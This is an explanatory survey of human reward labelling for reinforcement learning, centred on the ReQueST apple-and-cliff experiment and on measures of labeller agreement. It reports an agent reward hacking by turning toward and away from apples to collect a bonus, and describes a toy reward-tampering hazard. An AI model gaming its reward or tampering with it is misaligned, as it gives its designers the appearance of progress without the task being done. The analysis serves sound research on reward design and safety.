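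*Event2Reward* defines events instead of giving each frame a percentage. Waiting does not count as a stall if the task requires it. A failed grasp counts as a regression only if the robot was already holding the object, and new movement counts as a recovery only once the robot has restored what it lost. When the evidence is too weak to show which of two moments is further along, *Event2Reward* leaves out the comparison, whereas the apple labellers had to draw 0. Even with these rules, some annotations differed. AI and human annotations had the same main category for 87.6% of 8,146 trajectories from one source, and third-party reviewers left 14 trajectories unresolved.

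### Can people without expertise write or read a reward function?

Experts wrote all of these rules. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested whether other people could write them too. Fifteen participants watched videos of three tasks: a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to carry a passenger and charge its battery. For each video, they wrote a goal and a reward function. The goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end. The reward function was a grid of points for taking a particular action while a particular fact was true. For example, an entry might give 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

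The researchers calculated the best behaviour under each grid and accepted the grid if that behaviour matched the video. Participants got 21 of 45 reward functions right, but 8 of 45 goals. Their most common mistake with goals was to include facts that were true only partway through, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later put down. When the researchers added animations showing which facts became false, five new participants got 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 reward functions right. So the original advantage for rewards probably came from how the videos presented the task. Participants in the main study took 81% longer on reward functions than on goals and rated them more demanding (12.7 against 9.4 on a 20-point scale).

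People did better at reading specifications than at writing them. Another 15 people saw a finished specification and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They were right in 41 of 45 cases with reward functions and 42 of 45 with goals, though picking from three options is an easier test than filling in a grid.

The reading result is mildly encouraging for labelling, since contractors have to understand a specification, not invent one. But the participants worked with six or seven clearly listed facts in tasks without randomness, and they never had to decide from a blurred picture whether a fact was true. The test of correctness also accepted a wide range of numbers. A grid that gives 50 points for the right ending and none for anything else passes, and so does one that gives 500.

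## What happened when contractors sketched rewards to a written specification?

The apple instructions were part of an experiment on safe learning. A reinforcement-learning agent normally learns that a cliff is dangerous by falling off it, which is harmless in a game but not when the agent is driving a car. ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation) is designed to avoid such accidents. People judge scenes predicted by a neural network, and the agent enters the real environment only after training on those judgements. DeepMind (2019) tested the method on a simple navigation task and a racing game, using feedback from simulated users. Rahtz and colleagues wanted to know whether it would also work in a three-dimensional world with feedback from real people.

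### Apples, cliffs and blocks

The arena has two apples in the open and a third behind a gate, which opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent can move forwards, move backwards or turn, and it eats an apple by getting close enough to it. An episode ends when the agent eats the apple behind the gate or after 900 steps (about 15 seconds of play).

The hazard has two versions. In the cliff version, the arena has no walls. In the other, the game shows the agent its reward as the distance between two red blocks. A gap of about one metre means a reward of 0, and each further metre adds 1. An agent that pushes the blocks apart gets a high reward without eating anything, so any contact with them counts as unsafe. This is a toy model of an AI system tampering with its own reward. Each version comes in three sizes, and the small arenas are the hardest because the hazard is closest to the apples.

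Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each and produced about 15,000 recordings. The prediction network trained on these recordings and then served as a learned simulator. It could reproduce the gate opening when the agent stepped on the button. But it also made apples appear and disappear, and over long sequences the whole scene sometimes broke down into patches of colour.

### Two rounds of sketches

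For the first round, the simulator generated 500 clips from random movements, and a contractor sketched a reward curve for each. Training minimised the squared difference between the reward model's prediction for each frame and the height the contractor had drawn. The exact heights therefore affected the result, whereas Cabi and colleagues had used only the order of frames and the success band.

For the second round, a program searched for movements that the new reward model would score as high or as low as possible, and made 100 clips of each kind. Such clips tend to reveal the model's mistakes. If an unremarkable picture gets a very high score, a contractor can correct the score before the agent learns to seek out such pictures. After these 200 sketches, the team retrained the reward model.

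The reported labelling times are inconsistent. Rahtz and colleagues say that a sketch took about 90 seconds, which would mean 12.5 hours for the 500 sketches in the first round and five hours for the 200 in the second. But they report eight hours and two hours, or about 58 and 36 seconds a sketch. They also report only about 20,000 and 5,000 reward values, whereas 50 frames per clip would give 25,000 and 10,000. Perhaps the reported hours exclude some of the work, or the 90 seconds describes a slower early stage. The total labelling time is uncertain by a factor of nearly two.

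Once the reward model was ready, the agent used it to plan in the real arena. The agent generated 128 random movement sequences, each 100 steps long, and the simulator predicted the pictures that would follow from each. The reward model scored the pictures, and the agent carried out the first 50 steps of the sequence with the highest total score before planning again.

### Two apples out of three

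In the cliff arenas, the ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half of its episodes. A standard reinforcement-learning agent trained on the game's true rewards ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them by contractors exploring the arena. In the other arenas, the standard agent mostly pushed the blocks apart, and only the ReQueST agents could do the task.

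Rahtz and colleagues also tried simpler feedback, in which contractors marked moments as good (eating an apple), unsafe or neutral. Agents trained on these sparse labels barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating, so the reward model had very few examples of success. Sketches gave it a useful training signal in every frame with an apple in view. The comparison is good evidence for rewarding agents for approaching an apple as well as for eating it, but it doesn't show that the rewards for approaching need precise numbers. Nobody tested a middle option, such as marking each frame "far", "near" or "very near".

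The safety result depends even less on precision, because the specification treated danger as all or nothing. Labellers only had to recognise the hazard and draw the curve at the bottom of the scale.

Performance stopped improving after roughly 250 sketches. If labelling errors were random, more sketches should have helped average them out, so either those errors no longer mattered much or something else was limiting the agent. A consistent error, such as always drawing medium distances too high, could have been the limit, and extra sketches from the same person would only have reinforced it. The simulator and the simple planner are equally plausible limits. Random sequences of turns and forward steps may not have been able to collect more than two of the three apples in an arena with a gate.

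### Why 0.7 mattered so much

The coded bonus of 100 points was meant to make the agent eat apples instead of standing beside them. The agent received it when the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or lower within 15 steps (about a quarter of a second). The predicted reward should drop this way when the agent eats a nearby apple, because the apple disappears.

The bonus is large compared with everything else in a plan. With the discount factor of 0.99, standing right beside an apple for all 100 steps earns

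1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 63 points.

A bonus at step 20 is worth about 83 points if the same discount applies, so a difference of 0.02 in predicted reward can change what the agent does. If the predicted reward peaks at 0.71 on the way to the apple, eating the apple looks like the best plan. If it peaks at 0.69, the calculation no longer includes the bonus, and the agent may do better by standing still.

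To see how often this could happen, suppose the errors in predicted reward follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A frame that should score m then falls below the threshold with probability

Φ((0.7 − m)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.15 and m = 0.75, this is Φ(−0.33), or 37%. Rahtz and colleagues did not measure σ, so the table gives the chance of ending up on the wrong side of 0.7 for three possible values.

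| Correct reward | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.10 | σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (should stay below) | almost 0 | 2% | 9% |
| 0.75 (should reach 0.7) | 16% | 31% | 37% |
| 1.0 (should reach 0.7) | almost 0 | 0.1% | 2% |

Reducing the error from 0.15 to 0.10 hardly helps a frame at 0.75, because that value is close to the threshold. Specifying a score of 1.0 for the last frames before contact helps much more. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 is another option. With σ = 0.15, it would cut misses at 0.75 from 37% to 16% but raise false alarms at 0.5 from 9% to 25%.

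The contractors' printed instructions never mention the 0.7 threshold or the bonus. They ask for a height of 10 when the agent is very close to an apple, so a labeller who follows them exactly will draw well above the threshold there. But a cautious labeller might reserve 10 for frames in which the apple fills the picture, and stay near the guide line at 7.5 for the rest of the approach. That seems harmless to someone who doesn't know about the threshold.

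An approach also lasts several frames, and only one of them has to reach 0.7. If five frames should each score 0.75 and their errors are independent, the chance that all five fall below 0.7 is 0.37⁵, or less than 1%. Independent errors also produce more false alarms, since five frames that should score 0.5 have a 38% chance that at least one scores above 0.7. In practice, neighbouring frames look alike and their values often come from the same mouse stroke, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. A labeller who draws the whole approach 0.1 too low can put every frame below 0.7.

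Regression averages out some random errors because the reward model learns roughly the mean height drawn for similar frames. The average can still be wrong when labellers treat similar frames differently. Suppose that in 20% of the frames showing a half-transparent apple, the labeller decides that the apple isn't really there and draws 0. If the rest get 0.8, the average is 0.64, which is too low to trigger the bonus.

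### Earning the bonus without eating

Even perfect labels would not have stopped the agent from exploiting the bonus. The agent sometimes walked up to an apple, turned sharply away, looked back and turned away again, collecting the bonus each time. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. Under the instructions, the curve should go to 0 as soon as the apple is out of sight, so a careful labeller would have drawn the drop that triggers the bonus.

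The blur rule can cause the same problem. If the agent is close to an apple and the simulator's image then blurs, the correct sketch drops from a high value to 0, just as it does after the agent eats. Rahtz and colleagues report that predicted rewards fluctuated as apples shimmered, though the hacking they describe involved turning away. The hazard rule has a similar weakness. As they describe the bonus, moving from an apple straight to the cliff edge would also earn it, because −1 is below 0.1.

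The planner makes such accidents more likely to matter because it searches 128 predicted futures for the highest score. If each future had an independent 2% chance of containing a false bonus, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 92%. A fault that is rare in any single clip can therefore appear in most of the agent's decisions.

A reward model that received several frames at once could distinguish some of these cases, since it could learn what an apple looks like just before the agent eats it. Rahtz and colleagues regretted not thinking of this earlier. They had given the sparse-label model five frames at a time for this reason, but the sketch-trained model received only one frame.

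### How the team checked the sketches

Rahtz and colleagues first plotted the sketches in a grid and looked through them. They then trained a small reward model and ranked the sketches by how badly the model fitted them. The worst-fitting sketches often had serious mistakes, so the team corrected them, retrained the model and ranked the sketches again, repeating this until they found no more problems.

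This is an efficient way to find a curve that someone drew upside down or submitted too early, but it is much less useful for finding a consistent bias. If a labeller draws every apple 0.1 too low, the model learns the low values and fits them well. A correct sketch of an unusual situation may also appear near the top of the list because the training data contains nothing else like it.

The team also made histograms of the drawn values and of each sketch's total, maximum and minimum. They counted the sketches that stayed near zero and those that went above 0.7 or below −0.7. These counts can reveal a labeller who never uses the top of the scale, but they can't show whether a particular apple deserved 0.6 or 0.8.

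The team also used the value 0.7 to balance the training data. Most frames show neither an apple nor a hazard up close, so the team divided the frames into groups by sketched reward and sampled from each. Frames sketched at 0.7 or higher made up 40% of every training batch, while the "close to neither" group, which covered everything from −0.5 to 0.7, supplied only 30%. An apple frame sketched slightly too low, at 0.69 for example, fell into the second group, which also made the model less likely to train on it.

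The team held some sketches out of training to test the model on. The test error was a poor guide to the agent's performance, partly because the test clips came from random or deliberately extreme movements and didn't represent what the agent would later see. The bonus was also sensitive to exact values.

The team briefly tried to build a better test set by steering the agent straight towards apples in the simulator and sketching the rewards themselves. They gave up because they would have had to repeat this for all six arenas, though they later thought it would probably have been the most principled solution. Instead, they chose the reward model's settings by how well the agent performed in the actual arena. The final apple count is therefore a weak test of the labels, because the team had already used it to help choose the models.

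### Labellers or video?

When the deployed agent failed, Rahtz and colleagues restarted the simulator from the same situation and watched the predicted reward as they moved around. In one case the agent had turned its back on a visible apple. Its rejected plans included walking to it, but the reward model hadn't responded to the apple. Such complete failures were rare. More often, the prediction fluctuated, failed to rise steadily during an approach, or was too far from the specified value to trigger the bonus.

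The paper gives two slightly different explanations for the wrong values. Its discussion of feedback quality attributes the variation between sketches partly to the contractors' diligence but mostly to the difficulty of judging distance, which the poor video made worse. Its discussion of the agent's failures gives the simulator as the suspected main cause. The paper raises a possible lesson about how hard it is to sketch precise rewards, but holds off on "making any firm recommendations" because irregular video could explain the problems equally well.

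That caution is justified, because the experiment could not separate the two causes. Every sketch was of simulated video, so there were no clear clips for comparison. The table of data requirements lists one contractor for each round, and Rahtz and colleagues give no figure for how closely two people, or one person on two occasions, agreed about the same clip. Their results cover 15 runs per arena, from three reward models trained on the same sketches and evaluated five times each. The error bars therefore show how much results vary with random choices in training and testing, but not how much they would vary with a different labeller.

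To check whether the simulator needed recordings of accidents, the team removed every unsafe recording, trained a new simulator and had contractors sketch rewards for new clips. The resulting agent was about as safe as before, so the overall method doesn't seem to depend on one lucky set of sketches. But because the clips were different, the heights of the new sketches can't be compared with those of the old ones.

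### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have repeated the numeric part of the experiment. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) also used a learned simulator but replaced the labels with preferences between clips. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) tested ReQueST with a real user on a car-racing game, but the user gave the three sparse labels and drew no curves.

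Unlike the apple experiment, the racing study compared two labellers' answers to the same 600 questions. The questions followed the researchers' own method, in which a person says whether each of two simulated clips is safe and, if both are, which is better. Both labellers skipped 172 questions, often because the simulator had produced something impossible or the case was debatable, and one of the two skipped another 38. When both answered, they disagreed on about 2% of the questions that involved an unsafe clip and 23% of the rest. Much of this agreement probably depends on being allowed to skip questions, whereas the apple labellers had to draw a number for every frame.

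Kazantzidis and colleagues also deliberately made the simulator worse. One trained on 25 recordings instead of 600 could barely reproduce a bend in the road, yet a car trained with it still drove surprisingly well. With 10 recordings, performance collapsed. Simple judgements such as "on the road" or "on the grass" apparently can remain reliable when the video is poor, but we can't tell from this whether a precise height such as 7.5 would also be reliable.

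Numeric labels can also be wrong without a faulty simulator. In the trial by Cao and colleagues, annotators scored recordings of robots, and about a quarter of their direct numeric annotations failed review.

### Separating labelling errors from video errors

The apple game would suit a controlled experiment because the software tracks the exact positions of the agent and the apples. Researchers could record the agent in the actual arena and store the true distance to the nearest visible apple for every frame. The specification would then need a rule that gives one correct height for each distance, such as 10 at one metre or less and one point lower for each further metre, down to 0. If the nearest visible apple were four metres away, the correct height would be 7, and researchers could measure how far a contractor's sketch was from it.

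The same labellers would score the same moments in three forms:

| What they see | What can go wrong | Typical error (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear video with the distance printed on it | Misreading the rule, slipping with the mouse | 0.04 |
| Clear video | The above, plus misjudging distance | 0.10 |
| Blurred video | The above, plus loss of detail | 0.15 |

The errors are root-mean-square values on the reward scale from −1 to 1, and their squares are 0.0016, 0.0100 and 0.0225. In this invented case, drawing and misreading account for about 7% of the squared error in blurred video, errors in judging distance that occur even in clear video account for 37%, and blur accounts for 56%. Better video would therefore reduce the typical error from 0.15 to 0.10 at best.

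To make the blurred version, researchers could have the network rebuild each frame from the real picture, then add blur until the result looks as bad as the later frames of a free run. If the simulator instead ran freely for 50 steps, its apple might drift from the real one's position, and the stored distance would no longer apply. They could test drift separately.

*Autoencoder as a New Method for Maintaining Data Privacy While Analyzing Videos* reports a similar comparison with medical videos. Neurologists rated patients' movements in original recordings and in versions that a neural network had compressed and rebuilt. Their agreement was only moderate on the originals, at 0.459 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it fell to 0.302 on the rebuilt versions.

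Poor video made less difference in *Using AI to measure Parkinson's disease severity at home*. Agreement among experts was 0.879 on high-quality videos and 0.806 on low-quality ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Disagreements of two points or more occurred on 7% of the high-quality videos and 11% of the low-quality ones. But the two groups contained different recordings, so the cases may also have differed in difficulty. Showing the same moments in every form removes that problem.

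Labellers should also have a separate button for "cannot tell". In *Telehealth autism evaluation under suboptimal network conditions*, independent raters scored 10 patients from video at two mild levels of degradation. They disagreed nine times about whether an item could be scored, and in eight of those cases it was unscorable only in the version that froze more often. If the raters' only option had been to enter 0, these gaps would have looked like low scores.

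Each labeller would score some clips twice, on different days, and several people would score every clip. But agreement alone wouldn't show that the scores were accurate. Kubota and Fukiage (2025), in *Human-like monocular depth biases in deep neural networks*, asked people to judge distances in metres in photographs of rooms, with about 19 answers for each point. They split the participants into two random groups and averaged each group's answers. The two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.895 with each other but only 0.674 with the true distances, because people were making many of the same mistakes.

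They judged near points to be too far away and far points too near. According to the fitted curve, people see a point at two metres as about 2.6 metres away, and one at eight metres as about 6.5. Labellers with that bias who followed the rule above perfectly would draw 8.4 instead of 9 for the near apple and 4.5 instead of 3 for the far one. The curve comes from photographs of rooms, so it may not carry over exactly to a game arena. But Kubota and Fukiage (2025), in *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness*, found similarly consistent errors in a larger study that included street scenes. Hiring more labellers would not remove an error that they all share, but a correction based on known distances might.

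The experiment should also measure how the errors affect the agent's rewards. Researchers could train a separate reward model on each person's sketches of each type of video, then run it on new recordings and count how often it gives the bonus when the agent eats an apple and how often it gives the bonus when the agent doesn't. If models trained on clear video with printed distances work well but those trained on clear video alone often miss the agent eating, the problem is people's judgement of distance, which a sharper simulator would not fix. If the misses appear only with blurred video, the problem is the simulator. The agent that turns away and looks back would receive false bonuses in all three conditions.

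## How far do labellers agree with themselves and with each other?

Rahtz and colleagues gave no agreement figures for their contractors, but other researchers have measured how closely crowdworkers, passers-by and robotics experts agree with themselves and each other in simpler kinds of scoring. Only a quarter of the scores matched in one study and every label matched in another, but the researchers asked for different things and counted matches in different ways.

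### Measuring agreement

Suppose Ana gives five frames the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Ben, who draws everything at half height, gives 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5. A third labeller, Eva, uses Ana's scale but mixes up the second and third frames, giving 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.75 and 1.

The simplest measure is the share of exact matches. Ben matches Ana on one frame and Eva matches her on three. Exact matching is too strict for a curve drawn with a mouse, because it counts 0.50 and 0.51 as a disagreement. Researchers therefore often accept any difference up to some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.25, Ben matches Ana on three frames and Eva matches her on all five. The choice of tolerance is somewhat arbitrary, and a wide one makes almost any labeller look consistent.

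Pearson's correlation measures how well a straight line relates two sets of numbers. Ana and Ben have a correlation of 1.0 because his values are always half of hers. *Ten quick tips for getting the most scientific value* gives the example of Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures, which correlate perfectly although the numbers differ. Correlation therefore can't show whether two people are following the same numeric specification.

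Lin's concordance coefficient also takes account of differences in level and scale. *A robust permutation test for the concordance correlation coefficient* defines it, for two labellers with means μ₁ and μ₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, as

concordance = 2ρσ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²).

If the two have the same mean and the same standard deviation, this is just the correlation. Ana's values have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.125, and Ben's have a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.03125, so their concordance is

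0.125 / (0.125 + 0.03125 + 0.0625) ≈ 0.57.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between labellers with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ.

For numeric labels, Dₒ is the average squared difference between two labellers' values for the same frame. Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two values in the whole pool, whichever frames they belong to. For Ana and Ben these are 0.094 and 0.208, which makes alpha 0.55. Alpha works with any number of labellers, even if some of them haven't labelled every frame.

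The intraclass correlation, or ICC, starts from a model of where the numbers come from. In the version that *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* describes, each rating is the sum of an overall mean, an amount for the item, an amount for the rater and a leftover error. The ICC for a single rater is then

variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters + error variance).

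This is the absolute-agreement form. A consistency form leaves out the variance between raters, so a rater who scores everything one point too high doesn't lower it. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a consistency value above the absolute-agreement value is a sign of systematic bias.

| Measure | Ana and Ben (half height) | Ana and Eva (two frames swapped) |
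|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Matches within 0.25 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Concordance | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| ICC, consistency | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.55 | 0.91 |

Ben is closer to Ana by correlation, and Eva is closer by every other measure. Which of them is the worse labeller depends on how the labels are used. An agent trained on Ben's sketches alone would have the same best policy as one trained on Ana's, whereas Eva's mix-up could change the best policy. But if a reward model is trained on everyone's pooled labels, or a bonus depends on reaching 0.7, Ben's habit does more damage, because his best frame gets only 0.5. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes the same distinction for ratings of photographs, where consistency is enough to identify the highest-rated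 faces but selecting those above a fixed score requires absolute agreement.

The coefficients also depend on how much the correct rewards vary across clips. Suppose two labellers each make independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the correct rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their concordance is about 0.89. If the correct rewards are spread evenly from 0.6 to 0.8, it is about 0.25, even though both labellers are just as accurate. A test set with many blank walls and many apples at close range will therefore inflate the coefficients. For a rule with a threshold, the typical error in units of reward is more informative than any of these coefficients.

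### Scoring the same clips twice

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, tested whether people agree with themselves. They recruited 90 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge 100 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a green button. Each clip showed one movement of about four or five centimetres, and together the clips made up three successful attempts and three failed ones. Half of the workers labelled each clip good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The same 100 clips then played again, unannounced. Three robotics experts who had tried the study beforehand did not notice the repetition.

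The table compares the results with what people would get by answering at random.

| What counts as a match | Observed | Random answers | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label (good or bad) | 76.3% | 50% | 0.53 |
| Same score | 25.2% | 9.1% | 0.18 |
| Scores within 1 | 58.2% | 25.6% | 0.44 |
| Scores within 2 | 77.7% | 40.5% | 0.63 |

The random figures for scores come from counting the 121 possible pairs of scores from 0 to 10, of which 11 are equal, 20 differ by one and 18 differ by two. The last column is (observed − random) / (1 − random), so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

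Yu and colleagues conclude that scores are less consistent than binary labels, but that the difference disappears if small mismatches are allowed. The difference is no longer statistically significant at a tolerance of 2, but this is a generous tolerance because it counts anything from 3 to 7, nearly half the scale, as a match for a 5. Any scale will become as consistent as binary labels if the tolerance is wide enough.

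A fair comparison of scores and binary labels must correct for chance using each person's own distribution of answers. The corrected figures of 0.63 for scores within 2 of each other and 0.53 for binary labels rely on the random column, which assumes that people use every answer equally often, but some of the workers clearly preferred high numbers. If someone only uses the scores from 5 to 10, random answers fall within 2 of each other 67% of the time, and an observed agreement of 77.7% corrects to only 0.33. Binary labels are also affected, since someone who clicks "good" 70% of the time matches at random in 58% of cases, which lowers the corrected figure for an observed 76.3% to 0.44.

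Raw agreement can be almost meaningless when one answer is much more common than the other. Two people who almost always answer "no" will nearly always agree, even if they never pick out the same examples. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), raters checked chatbot conversations for several human-like behaviours. They agreed 95.57% of the time on explicit references to a relationship between the human and the AI, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.101. Raters would get roughly these two figures if they marked the behaviour as present in about 2.5% of cases.

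The button study also allows a rough estimate of error in units of reward. Between the two viewings, 33% of scores changed by one point, 19.5% by two and 22.3% by three or more. Even if none of the last group changed by more than three, the root-mean-square change would be about 1.8 points. Each score then has a typical error of at least 1.25 points, or 0.125 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. If predicted rewards in the apple experiment had errors that large, a frame that should score 0.75 would fall below the 0.7 threshold about 34% of the time. Averaging many labels would reduce random errors, and a specification might also help, since these workers had only a short instruction and a video of a person pressing the button. But errors could be larger on other tasks, because pressing a button is about as simple as robot tasks get.

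Part of the change between viewings came from labellers shifting their whole scale. Yu and colleagues counted a person's average as shifted if it changed by more than 0.5 points, or by more than 0.05 for binary labels coded as 0 and 1. By that standard, 41 of the 45 scorers and 33 of the 45 binary labellers shifted. If each clip's change were random and independent, only a few percent of the scorers and about a quarter of the binary labellers would have shifted that far. Among the scorers, 25 became more generous and 16 became stricter, so no single correction would suit everyone.

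The session took about half an hour for every kind of label. The apple contractors sketched for hours, though their anchor pictures may have slowed any drift in their labels.

### Comparing one person with another

Yu and colleagues also compared every worker with each of the 44 others who gave the same kind of feedback. On average, a binary labeller's pattern of answers differed significantly from those of 58.1% of the others. For scorers, the figure was 84.4%.

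This result comes from the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares only the overall distributions of answers and ignores which clip received which score, so it doesn't show what share of people disagree about the robot. Suppose one person gives 10 to the first 50 clips and 0 to the other 50, and another does the reverse. They disagree completely, but the test finds no difference because their distributions are identical. It would probably find a difference between Ana and Ben, even though they put every clip in the same order.

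The test can also detect more kinds of difference in scores than in binary labels. Two people who both call 60% of clips good look the same in the binary group, but in the scoring group one might give the good clips 6s and 7s while the other gives them 9s and 10s. So the gap between 58.1% and 84.4% is evidence that people use a numeric scale differently, as Cabi and colleagues also noticed in their sketches, but it doesn't show that scorers disagree more often about which movements are good.

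### Progress ratings and quality scores

Labellers may find it easier to use a scale consistently if its ends have a definite meaning. Yu and colleagues tested this in their 2024 tea-making experiment, in which one group rated progress and another scored quality. The table gives the average number at the last step of each video and the spread (the standard deviation between people, averaged over all the steps).

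| What the robot did | Final progress | Final quality | Spread, progress | Spread, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made no mistakes | 91.5 | 95.1 | – | – |
| Dropped the cup onto the table, then finished | 89.0 | 62.7 | 16.1 | 22.5 |
| Missed the stirrer and stirred without it | 61.3 | 23.1 | 16.8 | 21.1 |
| Missed the stirrer, then went back for it | 94.1 | 82.0 | 16.1 | 20.3 |
| Lost the cup at the start and carried on | 23.4 | 91.0 | 15.6 | 28.3 |

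The 68-point gap between the two final averages for the failed run is several times the usual spread within either group, so the choice of quantity changes the numbers far more than the choice of labeller does. It also changes the order of the videos, since the failed run, which ended without a cup, ranks last of the five by progress but second by quality. Averaging or rescaling would not reconcile two labellers who had understood the question in these two ways.

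Progress ratings had a smaller spread in all four runs with a mistake. The evidence is strong for the failed run and reasonable for the dropped cup, but for the two videos with the missing stirrer it falls just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.060 and 0.058). Progress ratings also seem to take no more time or effort. In a separate study of 40 people and three simpler tasks, the researchers found no significant difference between the two kinds of rating in time or reported workload.

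People disagree most about how to score mistakes. At the end of the flawless video, the middle half of the quality scores covered less than one point. It covered 44 points at the end of the video with the dropped cup, and 50 where the robot stirred without a stirrer. Progress ratings showed the same pattern less strongly, with the middle half covering about 3, 15 and 21 points. People agree on what a good performance looks like, but not on how many points to deduct for a mistake. This is a problem for reward labelling, because a half-trained agent makes many mistakes, and labels are most useful for correcting them.

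Yu and colleagues also compared the progress ratings with a reference curve that rose by one for each completed part of the task and fell by one for each step backwards. The correlations were between 0.974 and 0.983 for four of the videos and 0.895 for the failed run. These figures are for the average of 18 people's ratings, which hides most individual error. If the correct ratings rose evenly from 0 to 92 over 15 steps, and each person's ratings had independent errors of 16 points, the average curve would have a correlation of about 0.99 with the correct one. A single person's curve, which is all a project gets if it pays one contractor per clip, would have a correlation of only about 0.87.

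Ratings can also be highly correlated and still have the wrong values. The run in which the robot stirred without a stirrer has a correlation of 0.974, but its average rating ended well below 83, the value it would have if each subtask earned equal credit.

The public study was larger and found a wider gap in agreement between the two kinds of rating. Each of 40 passers-by used a game controller to make a robot arm pick up a jar of topping and pour it over ice cream, then rated both progress and quality at each of ten stops in a replay. The average spread between people was 11.6 points for progress and 25.5 for quality.

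But these people were rating their own demonstrations, so no two of them were scoring the same recording. Some attempts were smooth, while in others people shook the jar to test the grip or poured out a little topping first to check their aim. Quality scores should differ between a smooth attempt and a clumsy one, so some of the 25.5 points is not disagreement. The progress figure may also overstate agreement, because the arm stopped after every tenth of the replay, and anyone who answered 10, 20, 30 and so on without watching would have matched other people very well. The online experiment is the better test of agreement because everyone in a group watched the same videos.

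The final ratings in the public study were still useful. All six failed attempts received a final progress rating below 90, while successful attempts averaged 98.8. People could evidently tell whether they had put topping on the ice cream, even without a clear standard for what 60% progress should look like.

### Recent studies of robots and software agents

Agreement is close to perfect when people only have to record a visible fact. In *EndoRSI* (2026), a study of endoscopic robots, the outcome noted during the trial matched an outside evaluator's judgement in all 546 scored videos. Three raters also timed the successful trials. The absolute-agreement ICC for a single rater was 0.994 in one set of 48 trials and 0.956 in another of 76. Timing, like sketching, produces a continuous number, so people can give precise numbers when they can see what they are measuring and the unit is fixed.

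It is a little harder to be sure whether a robot has completed a household-style task. For *PROVE* (2026), which tests robots that move around and handle objects, a second annotator relabelled 1,000 recordings and matched the first on 95.4% of them. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students judged whether software agents had completed their tasks on a phone, and pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time. Successes and failures were almost equally common in the final data, so chance agreement would be about 50% and the chance-corrected agreement is about 0.77.

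*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports annotator agreement for three agents that operate ordinary computer programs. It gives both raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement based on how often each annotator uses each label. Two annotators agreed on whether the task was complete for 98.6% of the first agent's recordings, 97.7% of the second's and 89.2% of the third's. The kappas were 0.86, 0.88 and 0.77, which imply chance agreement of about 90%, 81% and 53%. Most of the first two agents' apparent advantage in raw agreement therefore came from one outcome being much more common than the other.

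Agreement drops when people have to give more detail. For *LocalLSTC* (2026), two researchers labelled 185 recordings of agents using a computer and could attach several labels to each. They agreed on whether any label applied in 87.6% of cases, but chose exactly the same set of labels in only 63.2%.

One person's answers can also conflict when the form of the question changes. Evaluators in *RoboArena* (2025) watched two robot policies attempt the same task, scored each for partial success and said which they preferred. In 11% of these comparisons, the evaluator preferred a policy that they had scored the same as the other or lower. In one case, both robots earned full marks for taking an object out of a bowl, but the evaluator preferred the one that had also placed it on the table next to the bowl. This was probably not a mistake, since the evaluator could not give more than full marks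 for the extra step.

Poor visibility may have caused disagreement in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025). Three people judged whether cars' automatic emergency brakes had intervened appropriately, using replays that showed the traffic from above as plain boxes. All three gave the same rating in over two-thirds of cases. The paper suggests that a driver's view would improve agreement, but, as in the apple experiment, there was no clearer video for comparison.

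Annotators can nevertheless agree well when they score the quality of robot recordings. In *RoboFAC* (2025), a project on analysing robot failures, their quality ratings reached an alpha of 0.86. *Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed results. Ten experts scored each robot recording from 1 to 10, using shared criteria that covered task success, smoothness, visible collisions and efficiency. The absolute-agreement ICC was 0.88 for one expert and 0.99 for the average of ten. Each expert's ranking correlated with the consensus of the other nine at 0.91 on average.

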